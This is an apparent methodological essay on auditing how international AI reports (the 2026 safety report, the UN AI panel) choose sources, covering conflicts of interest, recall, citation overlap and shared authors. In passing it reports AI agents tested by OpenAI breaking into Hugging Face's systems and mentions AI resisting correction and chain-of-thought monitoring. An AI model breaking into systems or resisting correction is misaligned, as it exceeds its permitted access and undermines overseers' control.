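Some members of the UN panel work for AI companies, including Joelle Barral, a senior director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a principal research scientist at Microsoft (Dawn, *UN unveils independent panel on AI*, 2026). These jobs are public, so an auditor can easily check how the panel uses evidence from either company.

Indirect interests are harder to trace. The *Panel Members* page of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes Yoshua Bengio as co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI, but his job title doesn't show who funds LawZero. The same problem arises for any member whose institute depends on grants.

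A week after the Preliminary Report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden criticised the panel for disclosing too little. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026), they noted that the panel named its four donors but didn't say how much each gave, in what form or on what conditions. They also found no declarations of members' interests. They wrote that this was "not evidence of capture", meaning control of the panel by outside interests.

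Tucker and colleagues' complaint about sources is more directly useful to an auditor. They say the panel's claims about AI capabilities rely heavily on evidence from developers or groups close to them, and that the panel doesn't explain how it corrects for this, although it is wary of developers' tests of their own systems. "Close to" is too vague to code. Their examples include forecasts of how fast the length of tasks that AI can complete is doubling, and the best-known figures of that kind come from METR, a nonprofit. An auditor could test the complaint by applying the five codes above to the sources behind each capability claim.

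Tucker and colleagues describe how other international bodies handle members' interests: searchable public declarations at the European Medicines Agency, disclosure before meetings at the World Health Organization, and confidential declarations reviewed by a standing committee at the IPCC. They want the UN panel to publish full declarations and set up a committee that can exclude members from work in which they have an interest. In their view, the member states and the UN Secretariat would have to make these changes, because the changes are outside the panel's remit.

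The dispute intensified on 25 September 2026, when the British news outlet Byline Times published an investigation, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026). Ahmed alleged that the panel has close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which the panel has assessed.

The headline reports an admission by the UN but quotes only the word "conflicts". That could mean that some members have interests that the UN knows about and manages, or that an interest affected the panel's work, which would be far more serious. The headline and the summary beneath it mention no denial, but they are too short to settle the matter. An auditor should get the UN's full statement and record who made it, which people or donors it covers, and what it denies.

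The allegation as summarised there doesn't concern the panel's choice of any source. To connect it to that choice, an auditor would have to show that a donor with a stake in an AI company also funded a panel member or the member's institute, that this member worked on a particular passage, and that the passage cites evidence favourable to the donor while omitting comparable unfavourable evidence. Declarations of interest would help establish the funding, but establishing the member's role requires a record of who drafted what.

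The panel's first thematic brief is some evidence that the panel is not simply biased in favour of AI companies. The brief came out four days before the Byline Times story and assessed how AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which announced the brief, blamed the neglect of "basic cybersecurity practices" and questioned how companies train such agents.

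But someone who funds research on catastrophic risk may welcome findings that make the risk look large, even if they once invested in an AI company. Tucker and colleagues ask why the panel gave so much attention to catastrophic risk in its Preliminary Report, and observe that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of its most prominent members. An auditor who looked only for leniency towards companies would miss this kind of bias, so the auditor should write down which findings each donor or employer would welcome before opening the reference list.

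## Finding what a report left out

A reference list shows only the studies a report cites. To find the ones it left out, the auditor needs a clear idea of the report's intended scope and a second list of studies on the same subject, compiled without consulting the first.

### Scope decisions and coverage gaps

Clare and colleagues restrict the 2026 safety report to "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They therefore dropped bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, as they explain in a footnote on p. 9. People can debate that choice, but the omissions were deliberate and not the result of a failed search.

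In the foreword, Yoshua Bengio explains the choice by saying that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest and that a narrower report complements the UN panel's work. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues had already made the opposing case in 2024, arguing that initiatives such as the UK's AI Safety Summit, where the report series began, concentrated on technical safety and speculative catastrophes and drew attention away from harms that researchers had already documented. A substantial part of the literature they collected was about bias and discrimination, one of the topics the 2026 edition dropped.

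An auditor can check whether the UN panel picked up the dropped topics. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists the panel's seven domains, which include environmental implications and human rights. None of the domain titles mentions bias, privacy or copyright, so the auditor has to search the chapters for them. The panel first met a month after the 2026 safety report came out in February, so nobody could have known then what the panel would cover. Bengio writes that the narrowing followed "extensive consultation" but doesn't say in the foreword who took part, so the auditor should ask for a record of the consultation.

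The footnote introduces the four dropped topics with "such as", so there may be others. The 2025 edition also covered the global divide in AI research, as well as market concentration and the single points of failure it can create. Neither topic has its own section in the 2026 edition or appears in the footnote. Market concentration could well count as an emerging risk, since training a leading model now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The auditor should record cases like this as "scope unclear" and ask the secretariat about them.

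Missing evidence on a topic within scope counts as a coverage gap only if it was public before the cut-off. It can be hard to tell whether evidence is in scope. A study showing that chatbots give worse answers in Swahili could fall under bias, which is out of scope, but Clare and colleagues write in their background chapter that AI systems underperform in languages that are less common in their training data. A workable rule is to treat evidence about any claim the writers make as in scope, even if the footnote excludes the topic.

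### Testing one question

Nobody can assemble all the literature on AI risk, so the auditor should test one claim at a time:

1. Choose an important claim in the report and turn it into a question that studies can answer.
2. Write the inclusion rules, using the report's own scope and cut-off date.
3. Search and screen the literature as for a systematic review, using people who have not read the report's reference list.
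4. Match the studies that pass against the reference list, allowing for preprints that later appeared under another title.
5. Divide the number of matches by the number of studies that passed. Researchers call this share recall.

For some questions, another team has already searched for and screened the studies. Clare and colleagues write that in experiments, AI systems often change people's views at least as effectively as non-experts do. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel asked almost the same question in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025). They searched five databases for English-language papers up to 22 May 2025 and found 199 records, of which 87 were duplicates. They rejected 63 of the remaining 112 based on title and abstract, then another 38 for their methods and four for missing data. That left seven studies with 17,422 participants.

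Clare and colleagues cite six of the seven, a recall of 86%. Their section on persuasion doesn't cite the seventh, *Can AI tell good stories?*, which tested health stories written by ChatGPT. Hölbling and colleagues mention it as a study in which AI failed to outperform people, so leaving it out slightly favours the view that AI is persuasive.

The missing study probably makes no difference to the conclusion. It had 734 participants, about 4% of the total. When Hölbling and colleagues combined all seven studies, they found almost no difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans, with an effect size of 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09), where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect. That fits the statement in the 2026 executive summary that AI-generated content "can be as effective as" human-written content. It gives less support to Clare and colleagues' stronger statement in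 the chapter that some studies found AI to be as convincing as non-experts or more so.

This test is imprecise because it uses only seven studies. If they were a random sample of all such experiments, the true recall could be anywhere from about 49% to 97%. The comparison set may also be incomplete. Clare and colleagues cite 11 studies that compare AI with people, and six of those are not among the seven. One of the six, reference 382, had 25,982 participants, more than all seven combined. Hölbling and colleagues may have missed it or rejected it under their rules. One person did their screening and consulted a colleague only about doubtful cases, which is weaker than having two people screen separately.

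Few readers may notice a study that appears only in the reference list. Clare and colleagues summarise seven experiments in a table and call them "a representative sample", but they don't say how they chose them. Only three of the seven compare AI with people. AI did better in two, on trivia and policy issues, and slightly worse in the third, on propaganda. An auditor should therefore calculate recall twice, once for the reference list and once for the studies described in the text or a table.

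### When a low share matters

A report can have low recall for good reasons. Clare and colleagues have a few pages for each risk, and ten studies with the same result don't all need a citation. Some omitted studies tested models that nobody uses any more, and others were badly designed. A citation to a review can also cover many studies. Reference 314, for example, is a systematic review of 56 papers on how well people recognise deepfakes. A simple count would treat those papers as missing, although the writers got their results from the review. The auditor should put such studies in a separate category, "covered by a cited review".

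What matters is whether the omitted studies differ from the cited ones. Suppose a search finds 40 studies of whether a type of AI tool causes some harm, and the report cites ten of them. Recall is 25% in both of the following cases:

| | Studies | Found harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited in the report | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Omitted, first case | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| Omitted, second case | 30 | 9 | 30% |

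In the first case, the selection was fair, and adding the other 30 studies would only lengthen the chapter. In the second case, only 17 of the 40 studies found harm, but readers of the report would think most did.

Counting studies is crude, because it gives a survey of 50 students the same weight as a trial with 5,000 participants. If the studies measured similar outcomes, the auditor should combine their results twice, with and without the omitted ones, and check whether the estimate changes enough to alter a sentence in the report. If the studies are too different to combine, a specialist could read summaries of all 40 without knowing which ones the report cites, write a short conclusion, and compare it with the report's. The second method depends more on judgement, but it suits subjects such as loss of control, where much of the evidence consists of arguments and laboratory demonstrations.

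A report's writers may have read a study and rejected it for a good reason, so they should have a chance to explain omissions before the audit is published.

### Estimating how much literature exists

An independent search misses studies too. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, tag them and put them back, then make a second catch. If a quarter of the second catch has tags, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish.

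The same reasoning works with two lists of studies. The report's list contains n₁ studies that meet the inclusion rules, the independent search finds n₂, and m studies are on both. The estimated total is:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

The added ones reduce the error when the lists are short, and keep the formula usable when they share nothing.

Suppose the report cites 200 relevant studies, the search finds 80, and 20 are on both lists. Then N = 201 × 81 ÷ 21 − 1, or about 774. The two lists contain 260 different studies, so roughly 514 are on neither. The estimate of N is loose, with a 95% confidence interval from about 510 to 1,040.

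The estimate of 774 studies is also mostly a restatement of recall as a number of studies. The report cites 20 of the 80 studies in the search, a recall of 25%, and the 200 studies it cites are about 26% of 774. The estimate is useful for judging how much more searching would be worthwhile, but it doesn't independently confirm that the report missed three-quarters of the literature.

The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make a study more likely to be on the other. Connected experts break this assumption because they read the same newsletters, attend the same conferences and recommend papers to each other. If those contacts raised the number of shared studies from 20 to 50, the estimate would fall from 774 to 318, even though the literature was the same size.

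The estimate can be wrong even if the two teams never communicate. Suppose there are 1,000 relevant studies, 200 famous and 800 obscure. Each team finds half of the famous ones and 5% of the obscure ones, or 140 studies in total. By chance, the teams will share about 50 famous studies and two obscure ones. The formula gives 141 × 141 ÷ 53 − 1, or about 374, little more than a third of the true number. An auditor who compared two lists by well-connected specialists would conclude that both were much more complete than they are.

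Lists that draw on different kinds of source cause the opposite error, making the estimate too high. If one team searches mainly journals and the other mainly preprints, few studies will appear on both lists.

Domínguez Hernández and colleagues found 64 papers by following citations from a core set and 114 by searching databases. Eleven papers were on both lists, for a total of 167. They didn't estimate how many relevant papers exist, but the formula gives about 622. Following citations favours well-known papers, which databases also tend to contain, and this lowers the estimate. But the citation search ran until October 2023 and the database papers stop in July, so papers from the last few months could be on only one list, which raises it. Nobody can say which error is larger. An auditor should use the formula only for two lists with the same dates and inclusion rules, and treat the result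 as a rough guide. If the same experts influenced both lists, the result is closer to a minimum.

### Using a systematic review as the comparison set

An auditor might hope to reuse the search that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) ran for *AI Safety for Everyone*. They searched two indexes of academic papers, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers on AI whose title, abstract or keywords contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". Other search terms covered the stages of an AI system's life, from design to removal. They also followed citations from 11 influential papers, because the indexes contain few preprints.

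The databases yielded 2,666 papers and the citations another 117. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh dropped papers that weren't mainly about AI, didn't give safety as a reason for the work, or applied only to one narrow use. They sorted the remaining 383 into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, the next largest with poor monitoring of AI systems, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour such as a system resisting correction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety research is much broader than the study of threats to human survival, and that it continues a long tradition of engineering safety.

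The search partly determined that result. In machine learning, "robust" often describes a method that copes with noisy data, so a search for the word will find many papers on noise. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they mostly left out preprints and online forums, where work on threats to human survival appears more often. Their review shows that the broader research exists but is weaker evidence of how large each part of the field is.

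As a comparison set for the 2026 safety report, their list has three problems. The search closed on 1 November 2023, so it misses the two years of research in which most of the report's subject matter developed. Many of the papers are about image classifiers and control systems, not general-purpose AI. The search could also miss studies of AI and jobs, or of AI-written propaganda, because they needn't contain any of the three safety words. An auditor who divided the number of shared papers by 383 would get a very low, almost meaningless figure. The list would be more useful for a narrow question on a topic that both it and the report cover, such as how to defend AI models against inputs designed to fool them, with a new search to cover the later years.

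The review isn't fully independent of the report either, since Atoosa Kasirzadeh belongs to the 2026 writing group. Kasirzadeh could have brought papers from the review into the report, which would raise recall, but that is no reason to distrust the review.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh published their search terms, so outsiders can find mistakes in them. One term is printed as "decomission*", which is missing an "m" and would not match "decommissioning". If the actual search contained this error, it probably missed few papers as a result, because the query included many alternative words.

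### Countries and languages

The Emerging Technology Observatory, or ETO, a data project at Georgetown University, counts AI safety articles by the country of their authors' institutions. These are its largest producers for 2019 to 2024:

| Country | Articles | Share of all articles | Share of top-cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 16% |
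| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 6% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 2% |

These figures are estimates. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covers 2018 to 2023, explains that a machine learning model selects the articles using a very broad definition of AI safety and sometimes makes mistakes. That earlier edition counted about 45,000 articles, of which 30%, or about 13,500, had American authors. The later count gives them fewer articles, although the field was growing fast, so the classification or the author data has probably changed. An auditor should use one edition throughout.

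ETO also warns that it counts only articles with English titles and abstracts, so it omits work published solely in Chinese. China's true share of the research is therefore probably higher than 12%, but these data can't show by how much.

For comparison, references 288 to 487 in the 2026 safety report are a block of 200 on deepfakes, persuasion and cyberattacks. All 200 are in English. The list gives no affiliations for authors, but 41 of the references are documents from a company, institute, government or international body, and those are easy to sort by country:

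| Who issued the document | Documents |
|---|---|
| American companies | 19 |
| American institutes and universities | 8 |
| American government agencies | 4 |
| British organisations | 4 |
| A Dutch company | 1 |
| EU and international bodies, including one industry coalition | 5 |

American organisations issued 31 of the 41 sources in this block, or 76%, and no single country in Asia, Africa or Latin America is represented. That share isn't directly comparable to ETO's 21%, which is a share of research articles. A high figure is unsurprising because most of the leading AI companies that report misuse of their products are American. The block also covers only three topics, and the full list contains at least one source in Chinese.

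For a fair comparison, two coders should look up the authors' institutions for the other 159 references and follow ETO's rule of counting an article once for every country with at least one author. ETO's column for top-cited articles is probably the better benchmark, because report writers tend to choose well-known work.

The auditor should also record where each study's participants lived, which can matter more than where its authors worked. Hölbling and colleagues note that their seven studies recruited people through online panels, mostly in the United States. Evidence that AI matches humans at persuading Americans may not apply to people in Indonesia or Nigeria. Clare and colleagues warn in their introduction that risks may differ between countries, but their section on persuasion doesn't mention this limit.

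Comparing a report against a set of English-language papers can't show whether it neglected work in other languages. Hölbling and colleagues accepted only papers in English, as did Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, so a report that ignored every Chinese-language study could still score 100% against either set.

To test for a language gap, the auditor needs a specialist who reads the language and knows its technical vocabulary, since searching for a literal translation of "alignment" or "jailbreak" may return nothing. The specialist should search a national index, such as CNKI for Chinese, and apply the same inclusion rules. Studies that also appeared in English belong in a separate category, because the report's writers could have found those without reading Chinese. AI-assisted fraud would be a good first topic because it occurs worldwide, and police forces and security firms outside the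 United States presumably publish reports on it in their own languages.

### Dobbe on system safety

Some critics object to how a report frames its subject, which can exclude evidence before the search starts. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology made such a criticism in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), published about a week after the 2025 edition came out. Dobbe writes from the viewpoint of system safety, a branch of engineering that studies how accidents arise from the interaction of machines, people, organisations and rules.

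Dobbe's first criticism is that the writers list risks without discussing how complete the list is or how they settled on it. This criticism seems justified. An audit finds the same weakness in the selection of studies, but here it is in the selection of the risks themselves.

In the second charge, Dobbe argues that the definitions in the 2025 glossary lead the writers to confuse safety with reliability. The glossary defines a "system" as AI models combined with components such as a user interface or content filter, which leaves out the people who use it, and it defines safety mainly as the avoidance of harmful outputs. A face recognition system can work perfectly and still do great harm if a government uses it to persecute a minority. AI weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but flying remains safe because pilots get real-time measurements and are trained for sudden changes.

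These examples show why the definition of safety matters when choosing evidence. Somebody who thinks of safety as a property of a model will look for studies of training methods and filters, while somebody who thinks of it as a property of a whole workplace will also look for studies of staff training, working procedures and bans on certain uses.

One could reply that the 2025 writers openly concentrated on technical ways of reducing risk, so leaving out other methods was a scope decision. Dobbe answers that the scope itself misleads, because nobody can tell whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it. Dobbe concedes that the 2025 definition of safety mentions use for "nefarious purposes", and that the writers describe system safety at the start of their chapter on managing risk, though not in the executive summary. Dobbe and the writers also agree that current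 technical methods can't reliably prevent unsafe behaviour. Adding the missing research would therefore give governments more options without overturning that finding.

The 2026 edition partly addresses the criticism. Clare and colleagues include system safety analysis in a table of risk assessment methods, with four references. They list Dobbe as an informal reviewer and cite a paper he co-wrote on the limits of training AI with human feedback. Shalaleh Rismani, who has written with Dobbe about hazard analysis for AI, is one of the core writers. They still leave system safety analysis out of the executive summary. Without the drafts and review comments, an auditor can't tell whether Dobbe's criticism led to any of these changes.

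To also check for a coverage gap, the auditor could search for studies on whether measures outside the model, such as staff training or restrictions on use, reduce harm from general-purpose AI. If the search finds 50 good studies and the report cites two, Dobbe has identified a serious gap. If it finds only three, the problem is mainly that few researchers have studied the question.

### Salvaggio on the UN panel's definition of AI

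The UN panel faced a similar complaint two weeks after its Preliminary Report came out. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the panel defines AI in a way that leaves out the people who make it. Salvaggio compares the definition with three earlier ones:

| Definition | Who sets the system's objectives? | Is its autonomy described as designed? |
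|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Humans | Yes |
| OECD, revised in 2023 | Not stated | No |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Not stated | Yes |
| UN panel, 2026 | No mention of objectives | No |

The panel describes AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", learning from experience in the form of data. Salvaggio objects that this wording makes software sound like a living thing, and that governments that adopt it may overlook the companies responsible for harm.

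The comparison is accurate, but the change began before the panel existed. The OECD removed "human-defined" in 2023, and the EU didn't restore it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI explains its broad wording by saying that learning from data unites current AI more than any single design does. The panel also addresses human responsibility elsewhere. Salvaggio quotes a passage on p. 38 of the Preliminary Report that names "design and deployment decisions" as the main drivers of harm, and argues that the definition undermines that passage. The panel's September brief on the OpenAI agents also criticised specific company practices.

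Salvaggio also claims that the panel's case studies mostly use language models to illustrate harms and other kinds of AI to illustrate benefits. If so, readers might conclude that language models are dangerous and other systems are not, when the difference comes from the choice of examples. An auditor can test this by listing every case study and having two coders record the type of system and whether the example shows a harm or a benefit. For each type shown mostly as harmful or mostly as beneficial, the auditor can then search for evidence of the opposite, such as trials in which language models helped patients or students, and cases in which medical imaging software or crop forecasts did damage.

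Salvaggio also suggests that warnings about human extinction act as free advertising for AI companies, and that Bengio's concern with such risks influenced the definition. Checking a reference list can't settle these claims, because they are about effects and motives.

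## Measuring how far reports share the same sources

When two groups of experts reach the same conclusion, readers tend to trust it more, which makes sense if the groups worked from different evidence. But if both took it from the same experiment, their agreement adds very little support for it, because a flaw in that experiment would mislead both.

Having no sources in common can be just as worrying. If two teams write in the same year, for similar readers, about whether AI makes programmers faster, and cite none of the same studies, their choices of studies start to look arbitrary. Two teams that searched well under similar rules should have found many of the same papers.

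The expected overlap between two reports' sources depends on how much research exists. If there are only ten good studies on a question and each team cites eight, they must share at least six. If there are 500 and each team picks eight at random, they will share 0.13 on average (8 × 8 ÷ 500). Sharing six would then mean that something had led both teams to the same papers. That may have been the papers' quality, their fame or a mutual friend's recommendation, and an auditor can't determine which from the count alone.

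### Three measures of overlap

The auditor first merges the repeats within each list and then looks for works that appear in both. Two simple measures turn the result into a percentage:

- The Jaccard index is the number of shared works divided by the number of works in at least one of the lists.
- The overlap coefficient is the number of shared works divided by the number of works in the shorter list.

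A third measure, the corrected covered area, can handle more than two reports. It comes from medicine, where researchers use it to check how far several reviews of a treatment rest on the same trials:

corrected covered area = (N − r) ÷ (rc − r)

Here N is the total number of citations, counting each work once for every report that cites it, r is the number of different works, and c is the number of reports. These numbers describe a grid with a row for each work, a column for each report, and a tick wherever a report cites a work. The grid has rc cells and N ticks. Every row has at least one tick, so the formula excludes one ticked cell per row and gives the share of the remaining cells that are ticked.

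For example, three reports cite ten works each. Three works appear in all three reports, four appear in exactly two, and 13 appear in only one. That makes 30 citations of 20 different works, so the corrected covered area is (30 − 20) ÷ (60 − 20), or 25%.

For two reports, the corrected covered area equals the Jaccard index, because N − r is the number of shared works and rc − r equals r. Publishing both measures for a pair of reports therefore adds no information.

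The next example uses the printed lengths of the 2026 safety report's list and the UN list, with an invented overlap of 60 works and no repeats within either list:

| | Invented case | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Works in the longer list | 1,451 | 1,451 |
| Works in the shorter list | 386 | 386 |
| Shared works | 60 | 386 |
| Different works (r) | 1,777 | 1,451 |
| Corrected covered area | 3.4% | 26.6% |
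| Overlap coefficient | 15.5% | 100% |

Even if the safety report had cited every work in the UN list, the corrected covered area would be only 26.6%, because the safety report's list is so much longer. A fixed threshold for "high" overlap, chosen for medical reviews of similar length, would therefore make these two reports look more independent than they are. The overlap coefficient avoids this problem but overstates overlap when one list is very short. A two-page brief that cites four famous papers could easily score 100% against any long report. The auditor should publish the raw counts along with whichever percentage seems most useful.

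### The safety report and the UN report

The comparison below matches the whole UN list with references 1 to 559 of the 2026 safety report. Those references cover the background chapter, the sections on AI-generated content, manipulation and cyberattacks, and part of the section on biological and chemical weapons. It follows five rules:

1. Repeats within a list count once.
2. A preprint and its published version are one work, even if the title changed.
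3. Different annual editions are different works, so Stanford's AI Index for 2025 doesn't match the one for 2026.
4. A regularly updated database counts as one work if both lists cite it.
5. A company's report and the web page presenting it are one work if they have the same title.

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Different works in references 1 to 559 of the safety report | 554 |
| Different works in the UN list | About 340 |
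| Shared works | 29 |
| Corrected covered area | 3.4% |
| Overlap coefficient | 8.5% |

These matches come from a single reading of the two lists, so a second coder might add or remove a few. Some also depend on the rules for what counts as a match. Four of the 29 are databases, three from Epoch AI and one from the OECD, which the two teams consulted months apart, probably seeing different figures. Two others are papers whose titles changed between preprint and journal, so only their authors and subjects suggest a match. Leaving out all six lowers the overlap coefficient to 6.8%. The 29 exclude one close pair: the UN list contains OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, while the safety report's list contains the announcement of it. Adding that pair to the full 29 would raise the coefficient to 8.8%.

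Matching the remaining references could raise the overlap coefficient but not lower it, since any new match would add to the 29 already found while the UN list stayed the same length. The corrected covered area could rise or fall. It would fall to about 1.7% if the rest of the safety report's list contained no further matches.

The overlap is only 8.5% partly because much of the UN list lies outside the safety report's scope. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites work on crop forecasts, teacher training, AI toys and facial recognition by police. About 80 of the 386 UN entries are also from 2026, after the safety report's cut-off, and most of those had no earlier version for its writers to cite. Excluding the works that appeared too late to cite would raise the overlap coefficient to roughly 10%.

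The overlap between full reference lists therefore reflects the reports' scope and timing more than how each team chose its evidence. To learn about selection, the auditor has to compare the sources the reports cite on a single question.

For example, Clare and colleagues cite eight studies of AI's effect on office work and programming (references 123 to 130). The UN panel cites four, including three of the same studies: an experiment on professional writing by Noy and Zhang, a study of customer support by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, and an experiment with management consultants led by Dell'Acqua. The overlap coefficient for this question is 75%, and the corrected covered area is 33%.

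So both reports rely largely on the same three studies when they say that AI helps people with this kind of work. The fourth UN source, which combines three field experiments with software developers, adds independent evidence. But the UN list omits METR's trial, published a year before the UN report, in which experienced programmers took longer with AI. The trial doesn't necessarily contradict the panel's claim, which is limited to "well-defined" tasks. Still, a reader who turned to the UN report for a second opinion would find the same favorable studies and no mention of METR's result.

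### METR's study of task length

One of the 29 shared works, a METR study of the length of tasks AI agents can complete, has an unusually large role in both reports. METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI agents attempt the same tasks. It then estimated, for each AI model, the task length at which the model succeeds at a chosen rate, such as half the time. Repeating this for older and newer models gives a trend.

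| Report | Entries for METR's measurements | How the writers describe agents' progress |
|---|---|---|
| Clare and colleagues | 98 | Agents reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 6, 11 and 169 | The length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months |
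| Casper and Mindermann | None in the executive summary | Agents' autonomy is rising, with no figure for task length |

The first two descriptions may both come from METR, although one gives a level and the other a rate. A rise from under 10 minutes to half an hour in a year is at least a tripling, which means a doubling time of 7.6 months or less (12 ÷ log₂ 3). That is close to the slow end of the panel's range, as one would expect if the two descriptions share a source. Clare and colleagues give no source beside their sentence, so an auditor should confirm this in the chapters.

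The panel makes clear that its figure comes from "one study", but its reference list makes that study look like more than one. Entry 6 is METR's March 2025 web page for the study, and entry 11 is the version in the NeurIPS proceedings, which adds the word "software" to the title. Entry 169 is a May 2026 page with METR's later measurements. The panel cites entry 11 for the statement that measurements "show accelerating AI capabilities", and entry 6 in a group of sources on how AI affects knowledge work.

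Software could easily miss this match because the safety report's entry links to arXiv, entry 6 links to METR's website, and entry 11 has no link. A program that compared only identifiers would find no overlap here, so an automated comparison can miss the most important shared source even when it correctly matches dozens of minor ones.

Because both reports base their claim about agents on the same series of METR measurements, they provide one piece of evidence for it. If METR's tasks are unusually easy for AI compared with ordinary work, both teams will have overestimated agents in the same way. Sharing a source doesn't make the claim weak. Both teams may have chosen METR's study because it was the best available, and a third team working independently might well have chosen it too.

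The auditor should therefore look for tests by other groups. Both reports cite RE-Bench, a test of AI agents on machine learning research, but METR also made that one. Both also cite GDPval, a test of AI on paid work from OpenAI, which has a different interest in the result. Clare and colleagues also cite tests such as TheAgentCompany, which gives agents tasks in a simulated office, and the Remote Labor Index, which tests them on freelance projects. If those tests also show rapid improvement, the safety report's claim has better support than a count of shared sources would suggest.

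### Sharing a supplier

Two reports can depend on the same organisation without citing the same documents. Epoch AI published at least 20 of the first 559 works in the safety report's list and five in the UN list, but only three of these works appear in both. The UN panel took its chart of rising test scores from Epoch AI's data, and the safety report cites Epoch AI on test scores, computing power, data centres and the energy that training will need. An error in how Epoch AI collects its data could therefore affect both reports even where they cite different documents.

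The auditor can add a column for the organisation that produced each source and calculate overlap again by organisation. This second figure can mislead, because large producers will nearly always appear in both lists, and two reports that cite different OECD working papers haven't necessarily relied on the same data. The column is most useful for measurements that few organisations make, such as how much computing power developers use.

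### When one report cites another

The UN panel also uses the safety report itself as a source. The 2026 edition appears twice in the UN list, as entry 10 from the report's website and as entry 21 from arXiv. The panel cites the two entries in at least six passages, including ones on new training techniques, developers' control over safety tests, and the shortcomings of governance instruments.

One of those passages is about the evidence dilemma. Both groups warn governments that evidence about AI arrives too slowly, but the panel cites Clare and colleagues for this point. An official could mistake it for a conclusion that two international bodies had reached separately.

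None of the three overlap measures captures this kind of dependence. The safety report appears in the grid as a single row ticked in only one column, although citing it brings in evidence from many other works. To correct for this, the auditor should replace each citation of another assessment with the sources behind the relevant passage.

For example, the panel cites the safety report for its claim that several AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Clare and colleagues list three works on this: a preprint (reference 75), a *Nature* news story (76) and an announcement by Google DeepMind (214). If these are the sources for the passage, the panel's claim rests partly on a company's account of its own model, and readers can't tell that from the UN list.

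The first full edition of the safety report is reference 50 in its successor. Citing an earlier edition to show what has changed is harmless. Citing it as evidence for a fact is more of a problem, because the reader then has to search another list of more than a thousand works. The risk of circular citation will also grow now that there are two regular series of reports. For example, the next safety report could cite the UN panel for a claim that the panel took from the 2026 edition, which would add a citation without adding evidence.

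### Shared contributors

Comparing names is quicker than comparing references. The table counts the people credited in both reports of each pair. The names come from the suggested citation for the 2026 safety report (93 names), the 40 members of the UN panel, and everyone Casper and Mindermann list as a contributor.

| Pair of reports | People in both |
|---|---|
| Safety report and UN report | 4 |
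| Safety report and Singapore report | 11 |
| UN report and Singapore report | 2 |

Four people worked on both the safety report and the UN report: Yoshua Bengio, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf. They make up a tenth of the UN panel, but only Bengio was also among the 34 people on the safety report's writing team. Ludermir and Schölkopf were senior advisers to the safety report, and Ravindran is listed on its Expert Advisory Panel, which gave only technical feedback. The two groups that chose the sources therefore shared only one member, Bengio, who led both.

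The safety report is linked much more closely to the Singapore report than to the UN panel. Six of the safety report's 34 writers contributed to the Singapore report, including Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the safety report, and Stephen Casper, a lead writer of the Singapore report. Bengio is the only person involved in all three. Agreement between the safety and Singapore reports about which risks deserve attention should therefore carry less weight than agreement between the safety report and the UN panel.

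A search for shared names misses people whom a report doesn't credit individually. Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, announced that several members of its community had contributed to the UN report. The institute also supplies five of the 14 people in the safety report's secretariat. Common surnames are likely to produce false matches. For example, Christopher Manning, a Stanford researcher and an author of reference 61 in the safety report, has no connection with Sam Manning of the report's writing team.

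Even a correct count doesn't show who suggested the shared sources. A person on two panels may have suggested half of them or none. According to Mila, the UN panel's members come from 37 countries. That diversity should make it harder for one person's reading habits to dominate, but 40 people from 37 countries may still read the same well-known papers.

### Citing one's own work

Contributors' citations of their own work are easy to count but hard to interpret. In the UN list, 17 entries (4%) name a panel member as an author. They cover 16 works, since the safety report appears twice, and nine of the 40 panel members are named as authors. In the safety report, about 45 of the first 559 references (8%) name someone from the writing team.

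Both figures are minimums, because both lists leave out some authors' names. The difference between 4% and 8% also means little, because the safety report's writers are mostly specialists in its subject, while the panel's members work in fields as varied as languages, child safety and physics.

Bengio, who chaired the safety report, is an author of references 41, 42 and 45, but another chair's team would probably have cited them too. They are a standard textbook on deep learning, a review of the field in *Nature*, and a paper that introduced a technique on which today's language models depend.

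Contributors' papers are more common among the works that both reports cite. Five of the 29 shared works (17%) have an author from the safety report's writing team. One of the five, a 2025 paper on whether people can monitor AI models by reading the reasoning they write out, also has an author on the UN panel, again Bengio. The higher share could mean that contributors promote their own papers or that organisers recruit people who write influential ones, but with only five papers it could also be chance.

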